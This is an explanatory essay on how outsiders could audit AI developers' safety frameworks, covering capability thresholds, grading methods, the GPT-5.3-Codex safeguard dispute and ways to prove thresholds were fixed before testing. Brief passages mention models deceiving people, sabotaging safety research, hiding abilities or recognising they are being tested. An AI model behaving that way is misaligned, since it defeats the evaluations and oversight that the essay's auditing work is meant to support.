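# Auditing whether AI developers set their safety thresholds in advance and met them

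## What the auditor is asked to establish

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which dangers it tests its most capable models for, which results require it to add protections, and who in the company decides. Most of these dangers are catastrophic, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model. When the developer later releases a model, it may announce that the model fell short of the framework's danger level, or that it reached that level and the added protections are enough. The auditor has to find out whether people outside the company have good reason to believe the announcement.

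METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more have since joined them, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The number of published frameworks more than doubled during 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), but it has not changed for some time. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) counted twelve in May 2025, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still counted twelve in September 2026. METR also listed twelve in December 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

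Some well-known developers are not among the twelve. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) recorded no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek and urged Mistral to publish one. An auditor has nothing to start from at these companies. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks. Those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none, so they give an auditor little more to start from.

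### From a danger to a decision

A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, shows how such a threshold connects to the rest of a safety framework. OpenAI (2026) still called the document the foundation of its approach in May 2026, and in August the company said it was rewriting it.

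OpenAI first chooses which capabilities to track: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each category, it writes a threat model, an account of how the capability could lead to severe harm, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves it. OpenAI then derives two capability thresholds from the threat model, High and Critical. In the passages that METR reproduces, a model reaches High in biology if it gives novices enough "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to create known biological or chemical threats. This assistance is judged against what a novice could do with the tools available in 2021.

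Each level has a safeguard standard, the protection the developer must have in place once a model reaches that level. At High, OpenAI must have appropriate security controls while it develops the model, and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model. At Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

No test measures "meaningful counterfactual assistance" directly, so the developer needs a metric, the quantity it measures, and a cut-off, the value of that quantity that counts as reaching the threshold. For the biology threshold, the metric might be how much more often novices complete a laboratory procedure with the model than without it, and the cut-off might be a doubling. OpenAI's published definition contains neither, and such wording is common. METR names xAI and Magic as the two developers that rely heavily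 on quantitative benchmarks.

The last part is the decision rule, which covers what happens when results are unclear. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that level covers a model that can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems by itself, or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. OpenAI called the assessment preliminary and had not classified Astra as Critical, but still paused work on the model that did not meet its stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments and restricted network access. Amazon's framework, as METR quotes it, has the company apply safeguards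 when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. On a literal reading, the same inconclusive results would not have triggered Amazon's safeguards.

The auditor also needs to know who applies the rule. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to outside customers, and gives a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board an oversight role. The Future of Life Institute had recommended in July that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

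Suppose a developer called Larkfield has a framework with a capability threshold for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if it can break into well-defended networks without expert help. The metric is how many of 50 simulated break-ins the model completes, and the cut-off is 20. The safeguard standard requires filters that block requests for attacks, plus identity checks on anyone who wants the model's full cyber abilities. Under the decision rule, Larkfield may not release a model that scores 20 or more until those safeguards are working. In June, Larkfield announces that its new model completed 17 break-ins and is therefore below the threshold.

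### Three claims in one announcement

Larkfield claims that it had a threshold, set it before knowing the results, and met it. "Met" here means that the condition for release held, either because the model stayed under the cut-off or because it did not but the safeguards met the standard. In ordinary speech, a model that "meets" a danger threshold has become dangerous.

Suppose Larkfield's public framework had described the cyber threshold only in words for a year. The test team ran the 50 tasks in May, saw a score of 17, and then wrote a cut-off of 20 into the test plan. Larkfield did have a threshold, and the model scored below it. But the team chose the number after seeing the score, and could have set the cut-off at 30 if the model had completed 24 tasks.

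Now suppose that Larkfield lodged the cut-off of 20 with an outside body in January. In May the model completed 22 tasks. The team discarded five tasks as faulty, including three the model had completed, and reported a score of 19. Larkfield set its threshold in advance but failed to meet it. Tasks do sometimes turn out to be faulty, but the January plan did not provide for dropping any, and 19 of the remaining 45 is 42%, still above the 40% that Larkfield had promised to respect.

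Suppose Larkfield reports a test result of 17 out of 50, accurately and with complete logs, and calls this "well below the level of concern", even though no document inside or outside the company defines that level. The result is true, but there was no threshold for it to meet.

Claims about when a threshold was set and whether it was met mean nothing unless the developer had a threshold. A developer that had one could have set it in advance and then missed it, or set it late and met it. The auditor can establish whether there was a threshold from the text of the framework, provided that it is the version in force at the time. A framework can have many versions. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and version 3.4. To establish when the threshold was set, the auditor needs dated records that the developer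 could not have altered later. To establish whether it was met, the auditor needs the test logs and the analysis.

### Who holds the evidence

The developer holds nearly all of that evidence. Larkfield picked the 50 tasks, perhaps from a pool of several hundred, and an outsider who sees only the 50 cannot tell whether the rest would have given a higher score. Larkfield also ran the tests, so it decided how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do, for instance by giving it better tools, more attempts or extra training on the task. A model that completes 17 tasks with one attempt at each might complete 25 with ten. METR found that seven of the twelve frameworks commit to full elicitation.

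Larkfield keeps the logs too, and an auditor has no obvious way to ask about a test run that is missing from the files. Finally, Larkfield decides what to disclose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that public information rarely lets a reader judge the exact conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings. Developers that open their records to outside assessors generally do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are seldom public, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

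All of this can happen without bad faith, because a team that believes its model is safe will find it natural to stop testing once the score looks reassuring. Publishing everything would not solve the problem either, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Brundage and colleagues accept this, and it is their main reason for wanting auditors who see the private material and publish only their conclusions.

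The gap in knowledge also exists within the company. Homewood and colleagues count senior managers, the board and most employees among the uninformed, along with customers and governments, because only the people who carry out the framework know how they did it. A board that approves a release may be relying on a summary from the team whose work it is supposed to check. An outside reviewer can sometimes learn more, and Homewood and colleagues cite evidence from other fields that employees tell reviewers things they had not told their own management.

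### Compliance and adequacy

An outside reviewer can check whether a developer followed its own framework (a compliance review) or judge whether the framework and its implementation would keep risk acceptably low (an adequacy review). Homewood and colleagues make this distinction and cover only compliance reviews. The three claims above concern compliance.

A developer can meet a poor threshold. If Larkfield had set its cut-off at 48 tasks out of 50, recorded it two years early and tested honestly, a model that completed 45 would pass. All three claims would be true, but Larkfield would release, without extra safeguards, a model that succeeds at nine in ten simulated break-ins. Real frameworks allow milder versions of this. Homewood and colleagues note that some companies define acceptable risk relative to what their competitors have deployed, so a developer might release a dangerous model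 after a rival has done so and still comply fully. A developer can also breach a very strict framework and still run less risk than a compliant competitor.

Existing judgements of adequacy come mostly from people working with public documents. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on version 2 of OpenAI's framework, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure the company must be that a safeguard works, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". An auditor could confirm that OpenAI had done everything in those sections without answering that objection.

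Compliance is the easier of the two to audit because the auditor does not have to decide how much risk society should bear. But a compliance review alone makes the developer that promised least look better than it should. Brundage and colleagues want auditors both to verify a company's claims and to evaluate its practices against regulations and industry best practice. Homewood and colleagues prefer to call voluntary audits "reviews", since an audit usually tests legal duties and gives more assurance. That distinction has weakened because California now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

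### The case for fixing the threshold in advance

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) makes the fullest argument that it matters when a developer chose its cut-off, even if the cut-off is sensible. It starts from the point that a capability threshold stands in for the amount of risk a developer is willing to impose on other people. A risk threshold defines that amount directly, as a likelihood and a severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

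Estimates of risk from AI are too unreliable for developers to base decisions on them alone. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use these estimates to set capability thresholds, then base release decisions mainly on the thresholds. The developer first decides what level of risk it would accept. It then models how a capability could lead to harm, and looks for the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold.

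Their argument about timing is that a company with a finished model has strong incentives to decide that whatever risk it has measured is acceptable, which is a form of motivated reasoning. At Larkfield in May, the people deciding whether 22 break-ins are too many have a launch date, waiting customers and perhaps a rival about to release. In January they had no score to justify. Setting a limit early also gives a test result consequences, where otherwise a company could produce a worrying estimate and not act on it.

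The principle also has support outside the companies that practise it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by Chinese researchers, calls for capability thresholds "set in advance" wherever the consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse. Its contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, though the report does not represent their employers.

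Recent events are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a red line. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely dated from 2023. Motivated reasoning would produce revisions at such moments, but so would honest learning if the old thresholds turned out to be badly drawn. OpenAI also said it was applying tougher safeguards than before.

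Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal gives a company more reason to produce a low estimate, because the company can no longer move the limit. Larkfield, for example, might use weaker elicitation or a harder set of tasks and get a score of 17 where a determined tester would have found 25. An auditor who verifies the date of the cut-off but takes the score on trust has not checked the figure that Larkfield had more reason to distort.

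They also want risk thresholds to inform decisions rather than dictate them, because the estimates behind the thresholds may be wrong. This is sensible advice for a developer, but it gives an auditor less to check. If a threshold is only one consideration among several, a developer can cross it and release the model anyway without breaching anything, unless it also wrote down beforehand what would justify going ahead.

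## Turning a safety framework into criteria that can be checked

An auditor can only test a statement that evidence could show to be false, and much of a typical framework is not written that way. Homewood and colleagues cite OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, in which the company called its own risk thresholds "speculative". They warn that a review of very vague commitments can become box-ticking, because almost any conduct would satisfy such commitments. Before looking at any results, the auditor therefore has to decide what would count as keeping each commitment.

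### Three ways to grade a framework

The easiest method is to grade the framework's text as written. The reviewer takes each commitment, such as a promise to seek internal and external feedback on a capabilities report, and marks it as kept, partly kept or broken. Outsiders can easily follow the result because each grade is paired with a sentence they can read. But two careful reviewers may grade the same sentence differently if, for example, they disagree about whether one email to a friendly professor counts as external feedback.

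A reviewer can instead work from a list of controls, which are specific policies, procedures or technical measures that either exist or don't. In Homewood and colleagues' example, the objective is to keep a safety case accurate after release. A safety case is the company's written argument that a model is safe enough. The controls include two named staff members who monitor it, a quarterly review of the threat model and a check-in meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls for each objective and notes any deviations. Auditors in finance and technology already work this way, and staff find a control easier to follow than a general promise. But drawing up the list costs money, and a rigid list can slow a company's response to a new risk.

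The remaining method rates the maturity of the company's processes, usually on five levels. If a company has committed to forecasting when its models will reach capability thresholds, the lowest level means it does little or no forecasting. At the third level, the usual target, it has a fully described process that it follows consistently and uses in management decisions. At the fifth, its forecasts consistently match those of the best human forecasters. The method suits work that is too complex to reduce to yes-or-no questions, and it encourages steady improvement. But it is expensive and can draw attention away from single faults that need fixing once.

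Homewood and colleagues suggest using the framework's bare text for a minimal review and controls for anything more ambitious. None of their suggested packages includes maturity ratings. These ratings are also the least useful of these methods for checking a threshold, since a company with excellent processes can still release a model that scored above its cut-off.

The developer, or a firm it pays, writes the controls before the review begins, so the developer could pass every control on a list that omits its hardest commitment. The auditor should first compare the list with the framework and report any commitment that has no control. If a commitment is too vague to support a control, the auditor should report that nobody can determine whether the developer met it.

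### One threshold, element by element

OpenAI's threshold for High cyber capability shows how much an auditor can learn from published text. The wording dates from April 2025, and OpenAI applied it in February 2026 to GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, provides much of the detail that the threshold leaves out.

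To describe the threat, OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm by either route. It found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid detection.

OpenAI's metrics are scores on three tests, one for each skill. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve hidden text. In CVE-Bench, which is the test of consistency, it has to find and exploit real flaws in web applications. In Cyber Range, it has to carry out an operation with many steps in a simulated network.

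Some of OpenAI's test material came from outside the company. The company took publicly available capture-the-flag challenges, had an in-house expert sort them by difficulty and kept only those at professional level. It ran 34 of the 40 CVE-Bench tasks because of technical problems with the other six.

To elicit the model's capabilities, OpenAI gave it a Linux machine with common attack tools and 16 attempts at each capture-the-flag challenge. OpenAI reports a "pass@12" score, which credits the model if at least one of twelve attempts succeeds. On CVE-Bench, it measured success on a single try, over three runs, without showing the model the application's source code. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that they don't hide what the model can do. On one biology test, GPT-5.3-Codex refused or gave a deliberately safe answer on 8.3%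 of questions.

OpenAI calls its cut-offs "canary thresholds" because passing them is a warning sign and doesn't prove that a model is High. Its decision rule is precautionary, so when GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests, OpenAI treated it as High because it could no longer rule that level out. Earlier models had each missed at least one cut-off, and the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership decided they were not High after reviewing those results "alongside other relevant evidence".

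An auditor who tried to repeat the decision from these documents would still have to ask OpenAI about every element.

| Element | What the auditor would still have to ask |
|---|---|
| Threat | Which past attacks OpenAI studied |
| Metric | How scores on web applications and undefended networks relate to "reasonably hardened targets" |
| Test set | Whether the six missing CVE-Bench tasks were harder or easier than the rest |
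| Elicitation | How much computing the model could use on each attempt, and how OpenAI chose twelve attempts out of 16 |
| Cut-off | Which scores counted as passing |
| Decision rule | What other evidence could outweigh a pass or a fail |
| Responsible person | Which executive made the final decision |

The missing cut-off is the most serious gap. OpenAI gives an indicative figure for one biology test (36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile of a group of twelve), but none in its descriptions of the capture-the-flag and CVE-Bench tests. OpenAI says the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was not consistent enough to be rated High. That model scored 87% on CVE-Bench, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. If the older model fell short on this test, and OpenAI used the same cut-off for both models, the cut-off lies between those scores. The scores differ by about three successes in 102 attempts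 (34 tasks, three runs each), while the six missing tasks would have added 18 attempts.

### Two readings of one clause

Within days of the release, a dispute broke out over which safeguards the High rating required. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The accusation concerned safeguards meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

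The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model rated High for cyber, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release. OpenAI reads it as requiring them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

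On the Midas Project's reading, an auditor would only need to ask for evidence that the safeguards existed on the release date, because OpenAI treated the model as High. OpenAI's reading would also require the auditor to assess the model's long-range autonomy, which nobody can yet do well. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure it and relies on proxy tests.

OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two capabilities. It treated the model as High for cyber because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking autonomy because the model "did not demonstrate" it in the proxy tests, and internal experts agreed. If OpenAI had applied its cyber standard to autonomy, the safeguards might have been required even under its own reading of the framework. The Midas Project made a similar point, noting that a less advanced OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing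 tasks autonomously.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-5.3-Codex as the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. But OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The difference would matter if a framework required a safeguard only for models that have reached a level, and not for models the company only treats as having reached it.

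California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so Nolan had no official ruling on either reading to report. An auditor would want an internal document from before the release that shows OpenAI already using the narrower reading. Without one, it is fairer to read the clause as an informed outsider would have in January, because outsiders had nothing else to rely on. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before it released the model.

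The same groups raised a similar complaint in July. Fortune (2026) quoted Calvin and the Midas Project's founder as saying that a model OpenAI had deployed internally appeared to meet the framework's definition of Critical, the level above High. Both relied on the definition's wording alone, because OpenAI had published no cut-off that could show whether the model met it.

### The same test under different frameworks

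Disputes about wording arise only when a threshold exists. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April. One of the two had no cyber threshold to meet. Both models attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The paper reports that GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts, a figure from OpenAI's system card, and that Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. The Mythos Preview figure comes from a later evaluation than the UK AI Security Institute's April report, which gave three of ten.

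OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, so the corresponding safeguards applied. Mythos Preview scored better, but Anthropic's framework required nothing in response to its cyber capabilities. Version 2.2 of the framework had described a dangerous cyber capability without deciding on a threshold or safeguards, and version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026. Anthropic could still take precautions voluntarily, but a compliance review would have had no requirement to check them against.

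The contrast is less clear than Anterola and colleagues suggest. They treat GPT-5.5 as the case in which OpenAI's threshold worked, and credit it with prompting a trusted access programme, which reserves advanced capabilities for approved users. But OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High two months earlier, and Fortune reported at the time that trusted access was already one of its safeguards. GPT-5.3-Codex had completed none of ten simulated attacks, according to Anterola and colleagues' own figures.

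A model would reach the proposed common minimum threshold once its rate of complete attacks is distinguishable from zero. One model for which OpenAI was already taking precautions would not have reached it.

The proposal is still a useful example of how to write criteria. It fixes the test, the software around the model, the number of attempts and a limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Success on this test kept rising as models received more tokens, with gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million. Without a fixed limit, the same model could meet the criterion or fail it depending on how many tokens it received.

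A single lucky success would trigger the rule, even though its designers included a statistical test to prevent this. The test requires the lower end of a confidence interval, the range of true success rates compatible with the result, to be above zero. With the method the designers chose, the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once. For one success in ten attempts, it is about 0.25%.

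Other thresholds are harder to turn into a test score. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on whether a model helps attackers enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", so checking it requires an estimate of that harm. Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attacks in a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage from a success, then subtract the same product for a world without AI. They arrive at about $68 billion a year for a model like Mythos Preview on general release. But their starting figure for existing cybercrime could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and many of the other inputs are their own assumptions. They chose not to base their proposed minimum on this estimate.

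Anthropic's biological threshold shows the trouble with reading a framework literally. Version 3.2 of its framework, from April 2026, does not specify which test results would show that a model has crossed the threshold. Instead, it requires Anthropic to make "a compelling argument" that the model does not significantly raise the likelihood of catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams. Anterola and colleagues report that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 that month, it wrote that "many models already" give significant help to people working on novel weapons, if the framework's wording is taken at face value. Such help is the criterion for the upper of its two biological thresholds. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed that threshold, because the literal reading did not match the risk it had in mind, and said it would probably revise the text.

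A reviewer who graded only the text might have reached the opposite conclusion. Anthropic's explanation may well be right, but an auditor who relies on it is grading an intention that isn't in the framework.

### How twelve frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, which they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the practice and 25% if it dealt with it partly and in little detail. Commitments worded with "may" scored lower than those worded with "will". Two researchers divided the criteria between them for the first scoring, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

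The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so developers could do much better by adopting each other's practices. The criteria that matter most to an auditor had some of the lowest scores.

| Criterion | Scores |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds described in words | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta highest, at 50% |
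| Capability thresholds with numbers | Eight of twelve at 10% or below |
| Numerical standards for safeguards against misuse | None above 10% |
| Outside verification that those safeguards are sufficient | OpenAI and G42 highest, at 25% |
| Outside replication of capability tests | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% |
| Promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | All at 0% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft highest, at 50%; seven at 0% |
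| External audit | G42 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% |

The high scores for external audit, an apparent exception, need careful interpretation. G42 promised an annual outside check of compliance with its framework. Stelling and her co-authors disclose that SaferAI, the risk management organisation where they did their study, helped write that framework. Anthropic promised a review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic had produced a capability report without checking whether its conclusion was right.

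Stelling and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to discretionary wording. Many developers write that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate". A developer that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise by discussing one, even if it decides against it. Developers also put off specifying their safeguards. Google DeepMind, for example, describes "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations". An auditor can find out which safeguards Google DeepMind eventually chose, but can't check whether they match what it promised, because it didn't specify them in advance.

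Developers have a reasonable defence, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody knows which safeguards will work against capabilities that don't exist yet, and a rigid promise could commit a company to the wrong one. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks work better for learning inside a company than for holding it to account from outside. That seems right, although a developer could keep most of the flexibility and still give an auditor something to check. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing optional clauses with conditional ones. For example, a company that now says it "may" consult outside experts would instead state the conditions under which it must.

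The scores measure whether a commitment exists and how firm it is, so a developer could score well with a threshold that is far too high. They cover only the frameworks, so OpenAI gets no credit for the tests it describes in system cards, and they predate version 3 of Anthropic's framework. Rankings also depend heavily on the method. Meta scored 21% here and Google DeepMind 20%, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The low marks for numerical thresholds are more reliable than the rankings, since a reader can check whether a framework contains a number.

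### Larkfield's new criteria

Suppose Larkfield addresses the same cyber threat but rewrites its threshold before testing its next model. Under the new text, Larkfield must add extra safeguards unless the model's success rate on 100 expert tasks is below 50%. The safeguards pass if harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that the model carries out, is below 1% at 95% confidence.

In a separate test plan, Larkfield lists the 100 tasks, fixes the tools and the computing budget, and allows one scored attempt at each task. It makes the chief security officer responsible for the decision. The auditor can turn most of this into controls and check, for example, whether the testers ran all 100 tasks and whether the officer signed the decision after seeing the results and before the model's release.

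Larkfield's criteria are now much easier to check than those in the real frameworks. To illustrate a measurable standard for safeguards, Stelling and colleagues had to invent one, which was that attempts to get round a model's protections should succeed less than 1% of the time. Larkfield has a standard of that kind, with a confidence level. But its 50% cut-off has no confidence level, and the company hasn't written down whether the figure refers to the score on these 100 tasks or to the model's success rate on expert tasks in general.

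## Proving that a threshold was fixed before the results were known

Larkfield dated its new test plan itself, so an auditor needs evidence from outside the company before relying on that date. The auditor first has to decide which event the plan should come before, because a developer has several chances to find out what a model can do before the public hears about it.

### Before which event

The public release date is the easiest to establish, but it is the least useful one to compare with the date of the threshold. Developers have normally finished testing by then, so someone who wrote a threshold the day before release had probably already seen the score. A genuine, correctly dated document could therefore still contain a threshold that the model had no chance of failing.

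Internal use begins earlier, but often still too late to serve as the deadline for fixing a threshold. Employees who work with a model every day for a month learn a lot about its hacking skills without a formal test, and some of them may help choose the threshold.

The first evaluation is hard to date, although it seems the natural deadline for fixing the threshold because it produces the first results. METR notes that frameworks typically schedule evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment, so the first score may come from a partly trained version of the model, months before the official test. Someone at Larkfield could also run the model on the 100 tasks and keep no record, and an outsider would struggle to rule that out.

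An auditor should ask for a threshold set before the training run, when nobody can have tested the model because it does not yet exist. The start of a large run is also harder to misdate than the start of a test, since the run occupies many chips and leaves traces in bills and schedules that the safety team doesn't control. A threshold set between training and the first evaluation is weaker evidence, because it depends on the developer's word that nobody had yet tried the tasks on the model.

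Some models, however, have no clear starting point. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it can now improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". In September 2026 the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had performed poorly on tests of how well it kept to what people wanted. OpenAI hoped to give the same base model more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

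A developer that chooses a cut-off before such a run hasn't tested the new model, but it has fully tested a close relative. Suppose Larkfield's last model solved 44 of the 100 tasks, and its recent training runs have each added about three. Even before training starts, Larkfield can be fairly confident that the new model will score below a cut-off of 50. It isn't wrong for Larkfield to look at the earlier score, since it could hardly choose a sensible cut-off without one. But the auditor should ask for all earlier results on the same tasks and report them next to the cut-off.

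### What a late choice costs

Suppose a model really is dangerous, and Larkfield has ten tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it. If Larkfield names one test in advance, the chance of a false pass is 5%. If it runs all ten and then decides which one counts, a single lucky result is enough. The tests are independent, so the chance that all ten correctly flag the model is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The chance that at least one clears it is

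1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

If each test has a 5% chance of producing a particular result by luck, the chance that at least one does so is about 23% with five independent tests and about 64% with twenty. Results from real tests of the same skill tend to be correlated, which lowers these figures. If ten tests always gave the same result, the chance would stay at 5%. However correlated the results are, the chance with ten tests can't exceed 50%, the sum of the separate chances.

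Larkfield could keep all ten tests if it said beforehand how it would combine their results. It might require the model to pass every test, as a cautious developer would. If a single pass were enough, Larkfield would have to make each test much stricter, cutting its chance of a false pass to about 0.5%, to keep the overall chance at 5%.

Choosing the cut-off late is worse than choosing the test late, because a developer that can pick any number needs no luck at all.

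The plan should also include the number of test prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how a laboratory can calculate, before it runs a test, how many prompts it needs to support a given claim. To keep the risk of false certification below 5% when the harm rate is 1%, the laboratory needs 299 prompts and no harmful answers. Larkfield's safeguard standard, harmful compliance below 1% at 95% confidence, has the same form.

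Suppose Larkfield sends 299 harmful requests and the model carries out one of them. Larkfield could then extend the test to 473 requests, since a test planned at that length allows one failure. Either length would be sound if Larkfield had chosen it at the start. But if the true rate is exactly 1%, a company that extends the test only after seeing one failure passes about 7.6% of the time, not the 5% or less it promised.

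### A gate before training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Safety cases usually concern deployment, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), but OpenAI would require the documentation while the model is still in training.

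OpenAI's guidelines cover training methods, containment and monitoring. They ask developers to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested and to set specific thresholds that would block progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also recommend keeping records of what AI agents did in write-once storage, so that nobody can edit them later. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) that several senior managers would review each safety case and that any of them could veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

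Much of what the guidelines call for would help an auditor date a threshold. If a blocking threshold is in the safety case, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist each sign it before the run goes ahead, all three would have to cooperate to backdate it. The guidelines also call for written dissents, which thezvi lists among their headings. If someone disputes a particular number in a dissent written before the run, that is good evidence that the number existed by then. But everyone who signs works for OpenAI. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, and doubts that even the full list would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

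The word "continue" also matters because a safety case for the next stage of a training run may come after tests on the model from the previous stage. The auditor would need to compare the date of each safety case with the dates of the results from that run, not just with the date training started.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't set conditions for internal use or release. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices. By November, it said it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

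In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller ones to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The hold was more than symbolic, since the tighter security that OpenAI introduced that summer caused significant costs and delays to its research. But the statement did not specify how much evidence would be enough, so an auditor relying on it could not tell whether any later decision to proceed was based on the evidence or on impatience.

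### Evidence of the date

Once the auditor knows which event matters, the developer has to show that it set its threshold before that event. The usual kinds of evidence differ in who controls the recorded date. The table lists them from weakest to strongest as proof of date.

| Evidence | Who supplies the date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal documents and code history | The developer | Staff can set or change the date |
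| Dated publication | The developer, unless others kept copies | The developer can edit its own website |
| Deposit with an auditor or regulator | The body that receives the document | The date is only as reliable as that body |
| Trusted timestamp or published hash commitment | An outside service, or everyone who saw the publication | It proves nothing about how the developer used the document |

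Git, the system most programmers use to record changes to code, normally takes its dates from the programmer's own computer, and a user can enter any date. But each saved version contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so if an outsider already holds a recent fingerprint, the developer can't rewrite the earlier history undetected. Larkfield could improve its weakest evidence with almost no effort by sending its auditor the latest fingerprint every week.

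Publishing a threshold in advance lets outsiders object to a weak cut-off while there is still time to change it. Publication proves the date only if there are copies outside the developer's control, such as in a web archive or a newspaper.

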